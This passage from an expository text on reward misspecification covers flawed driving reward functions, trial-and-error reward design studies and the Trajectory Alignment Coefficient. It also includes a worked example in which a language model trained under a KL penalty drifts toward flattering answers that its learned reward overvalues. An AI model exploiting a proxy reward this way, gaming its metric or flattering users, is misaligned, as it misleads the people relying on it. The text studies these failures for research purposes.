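The argument assumes that one Markov reward expresses people's broad values. That may be false, since Abel and colleagues proved that there are preferences over policies that no Markov reward can express. People also disagree. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with a stake in how a car drives, and note that different regions might need different reward functions.

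This objection does little to defend proxies. The definition of hackability needs only a ranking, and a ranking with no reward function behind it can still disagree with the proxy. Suppose people only sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable, accepting those with a return of at least 3 under function C, [[0, 4], [0, 1]]. This ranking is much coarser than C's, and C never reverses it. But the boundary runs through the middle of the quadrilateral of policies. If a proxy's arrow isn't parallel to C's, its contour lines cross the boundary, and near the crossing some unacceptable policy has a higher proxy return than some acceptable one. For example, the proxy [[0, 4], [0, 0]] gives π11 a return of 2 and the policy at (0, 0.7) a return of 2.8. Their returns under C are 3.5 and 2.8, so only π11 is acceptable.

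Another response is to treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the specification. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that infers which true objectives could have led a designer to write that reward for the training situations they had in mind, then plans cautiously in new situations. On this view, the ranking is good evidence only about the policies and situations the designer had thought about.

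### Nine reward functions for driving

People may be unable to write down their values but still be sure that one outcome is better than another. Knox and colleagues used such judgments to test published reward functions for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten closely, nine of which gave enough detail for the test. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions ranked the car that crashes higher.

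This pair is clearly reversed. Progress towards the destination outweighs a collision, so a half-trained agent that keeps crashing can score better than one that doesn't drive. A fully trained car would not necessarily crash, since a completed trip may well score higher than either.

The two remaining reward functions failed a finer test. If a reward function ranks a successful trip above staying parked, and staying parked above a crash, it rates driving and staying parked equally at some crash rate. For example, if a successful trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, the two are equal at five successful trips per crash. Knox and colleagues converted these rates into kilometres per collision and compared them with accident figures for American drivers. None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old, by their estimate.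 Even the strictest would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimated for those teenagers. That estimate is rough, and one of the nine reward functions came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply, but neither point explains much of so large a gap.

Knox and colleagues argue that designers don't need low crash penalties as a training aid. If the penalty is too high, an agent that still drives badly learns not to move at all. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest that the designer could start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the reward function that defines the task would still rank policies correctly.

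They also found that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. They studied eight of these 13 papers closely, and none discussed whether the extra rewards left the best policies unchanged, as potential shaping would. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

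### Rewards written by trial and error

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had adjusted the reward until the trained agent behaved well. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning do the same. Their agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The aim is for it to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

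In the end, 53 percent of them submitted a reward function whose optimal policy did not solve the task in every layout. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the reward functions worked, but only 47 percent did when they were in opposite corners. This fits the view of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that a written reward is reliable mainly in the situations its designer had in mind.

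One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be only hungry than only thirsty. The resulting rewards were 1 for neither, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. The optimal policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink for ever, even though each number seems sensible. An agent that stays collects 0.3 at nearly every step, whereas one that heads for the food may become thirsty and have to walk back at −1 per step.

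Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants set rewards by judging how good each state was, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Most participants were ranking states, but a reward function's effect depends on how it ranks policies. As the corridor example showed, a proxy can rank every state correctly and still rank policies in the wrong order. Experts in this study made the same mistake in a task where they had to choose four numbers.

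A policy ordering also leaves out how easy a reward function is to learn from, so two reward functions that rank all policies identically may lead to very different behaviour after training. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the task. The ranking with a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the one with 0.8 (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical). Changing the discount factor changes the policy orderings, so some difference is expected. But changing only the learning rate, which leaves every ordering the same, gave a correlation of 0.11. In another test, training on a single reward function gave a score of about 232,000 with one learning algorithm and 107 with another.

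This makes trial and error a poor way to judge a reward function. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better than their submission with at least one standard algorithm. All these results come from one small domain, chosen because its true measure of success is easy to write down.

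### Scoring a ranking against people's preferences

A designer without a true reward function can't compute a STARC distance, but can ask a person to rank some runs and check how many pairs the reward function ranks the same way. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If no pairs tie, it is

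(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / (all pairs)

so it runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for full agreement. Ties change only the denominator. The score depends on nothing but the rankings, so positive scaling never affects it, and neither does potential shaping as long as the runs in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

Their example uses the returns above, with 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It adds a car that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes, whose expected return is 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 50 = 4. The reward function ranks this car above one that stays parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

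Eleven practitioners took part in a study of whether the score helps people choose between two reward functions for the grid with food and water. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time when they saw only the reward functions and a ranking of 12 runs, and 93 percent of the time when they also saw the score. They rated the work as less demanding with the score, at 1.96 versus 3.19 on a seven-point scale. Three participants made no mistakes even without the score. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so the study didn't test how well the score works with a real person's inconsistent judgements.

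A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), did use a person's judgements. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated spacecraft and chose the better landing in each. Eleven practitioners then set the eight weights of a reward function for the landing task. All of them could see the returns that their weights gave to a sample of the filmed runs, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's reward functions landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five. With groups this small, the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was slow even with the score, taking an average of 44 changes to the weights, compared with 50 without it.

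The score counts every reversed pair equally, which can hide how much is wrong. In the driving example, the order of the only reversed pair determines whether to send out a car that crashes on every tenth trip. A perfect score on a few runs is also weak evidence about policies that nobody ranked. Raising the crash penalty from 50 to 91 corrects the reversed pair and raises the score to 1, but the reward function still ranks a car that crashes on every twentieth trip above one that stays parked.

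### Rewards learned from judgements

Instead of adjusting weights by hand, one can fit a reward function to the judgements. In the follow-up study, Muslimani and colleagues trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of their score, the average over all judged pairs of

y · tanh(α · (G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)))

where G is the return of a run, y is 1 if the person prefers run τ₁ and −1 if they prefer τ₂, and α sets how steep the function is. In three simulated control tasks, these models did at least as well as models trained with the usual loss. They prove that if the judgements contain no errors and some model can match them all, then as α grows the best models are exactly those that rank every judged pair correctly.

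The set of reward functions consistent with a ranking may be large. Crash penalties of 91 and 500 both rank a success above staying parked and staying parked above a crash, so comparing these three outcomes cannot distinguish the two penalties. But a car that crashes on one trip in twenty averages about 5 per trip under the first penalty and −15.5 under the second. Determining the penalty would require asking about risks, as Knox and colleagues did with their crash rates.

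Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study this problem for several sources of data. Even unlimited data can be consistent with more than one reward function, which is harmless if they all lead to the same outcome in the intended use. For example, demonstrations of an optimal policy may be enough to reproduce that policy, but they don't determine how to rank other policies, which matters if training stops early.

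A reward learned from limited data can also be very accurate on that data and still lead to the worst possible policy. Suppose the true reward is function C and the data come from a reference policy that nearly always leaves state 0 and leaves state 1 about 40 percent of the time. The agent stays in state 0 in only one of every 1,000 state-action pairs. The learned reward gives 3 for staying in state 0, where the true reward is 0, and is correct everywhere else. Its mean squared error on the data is only 9/1,000, or 0.009. Under the learned reward, π00 returns 4.5, π01 and π10 return 4, and π11 returns 3.5. Optimising it therefore leads to π00, which never leaves state 0 and has a true return of 0, the lowest possible.

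Data spread more evenly across state-action pairs would have prevented this. If each pair makes up at least a share d of the data, the error for any one pair is at most √(MSE/d), where MSE is the mean squared error. Optimising the learned reward then lowers the true return by at most 2 · √(MSE/d)/(1 − γ). If each pair makes up a quarter of the data, the same MSE of 0.009 limits the loss to 0.76 out of 4. So for any dataset that covers every pair, a low enough MSE guarantees a small loss. But no single threshold works for all datasets, because d can be arbitrarily small. With a million state-action pairs, d is at most one in a million, and for this bound to guarantee that no error exceeds 0.1, the MSE must be at most 0.00000001.

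Keeping the agent close to the policy that produced the data also limits the damage from errors in the reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error in reward per step under a new policy is at most √(MSE · (1 + χ²)), where χ² is the measure Laidlaw and colleagues use for the divergence between the two policies' visit counts. For π00, χ² is about 560, which gives a bound of 2.25, and π00's average error equals that bound. For a policy with a χ² of 1, the bound is 0.13.

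The reward is still hackable close to the reference policy. Suppose the agent follows π00 with probability 0.01 and the reference policy otherwise. This mixture's χ² divergence from the reference policy is only 0.06, but its learned return is 0.007 higher and its true return is 0.037 lower. A limit on divergence caps the loss in true return, but the learned reward still ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

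### Why staying close to a reference model is not enough

The same holds for language models. Here a policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to each prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. That is far more than the number of weights in any network, so Theorem 1 doesn't strictly apply. But for a reversed pair to exist, it is enough that the network can move a little probability from one answer to another.

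Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The good answer has a true reward of 1, and the dull and flattering answers have 0. The learned reward is 1 for the good answer, 0 for the dull one and 2 for the flattering one, because the raters liked flattery. The reference model gives the good answer with probability 0.3, the dull one with 0.69 and the flattering one with 0.01. Moving 0.005 of probability from the good answer to the flattering one raises the learned reward by 0.005 and lowers the true reward by the same amount. The new model's KL divergence from the reference, the usual measure of distance, is about 0.001. Under a tighter KL limit, a smaller shift would still raise the learned reward and lower the true one.

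Developers often maximise the learned reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| β | Learned reward | True reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
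| 0.25 | 1.62 | 0.35 | 2.64 |
| 0.2 | 1.83 | 0.17 | 3.55 |

At first the true reward rises, because the good answer takes probability from the dull one. The flattering answer starts out rare, but its probability grows faster, and with β = 0.2 the model is worse than the reference. The learned reward function is the same in every row, so the outcome depends on the strength of the penalty. The model's expected learned reward rises all the way down the table, so it can't be used to tell where to stop.

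A small enough KL divergence guarantees a small loss. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in expected true reward to √(KL/2). At a divergence of 2, this limit is 1, the whole range of rewards, so it guarantees nothing. Because the divergence adds up over an answer, 500 tokens with an average divergence of 0.004 each are enough to reach 2.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model without a penalty, which produced a real case of such a reversal. The small reward model and the much larger one rank the trained model and the original model in opposite orders. The larger reward model was used in place of the true reward, though it is also a learned proxy for what people want.

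### Checking the policy instead of the reward

Following the advice to validate policies before deployment avoids much of this. A proxy has to rank an enormous set of policies correctly, but validation only has to assess the policy that training produced, and perhaps the one it would replace. If people can judge these two directly, it doesn't matter how many other pairs the proxy ranks in the wrong order. Validation also works for a reward function that nobody would accept as a specification, as long as training on it produces a good policy.

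Rare failures are the main difficulty. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one run in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Those runs must also resemble the situations in which the agent will work. Many of the reward functions that Booth and colleagues found to fail when food and water were in opposite corners of the grid would have passed a test with them in neighbouring corners.

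Repeating the check also weakens it. If developers work by trial and error, adjusting the reward and retraining until a policy passes, they are optimising the result of the check, which becomes another proxy. A final test that nobody has used for tuning would help, but only until developers use its results to guide the next round.

The measure used for checking may also be a proxy from the start. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how far the cars travel per disengagement, which is when the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. It also requires them to report every collision, so one can calculate the distance per collision. Knox and colleagues point out that disengagements often prevent collisions. A more cautious safety driver can therefore make the same car look worse on distance per disengagement but better on distance per collision.
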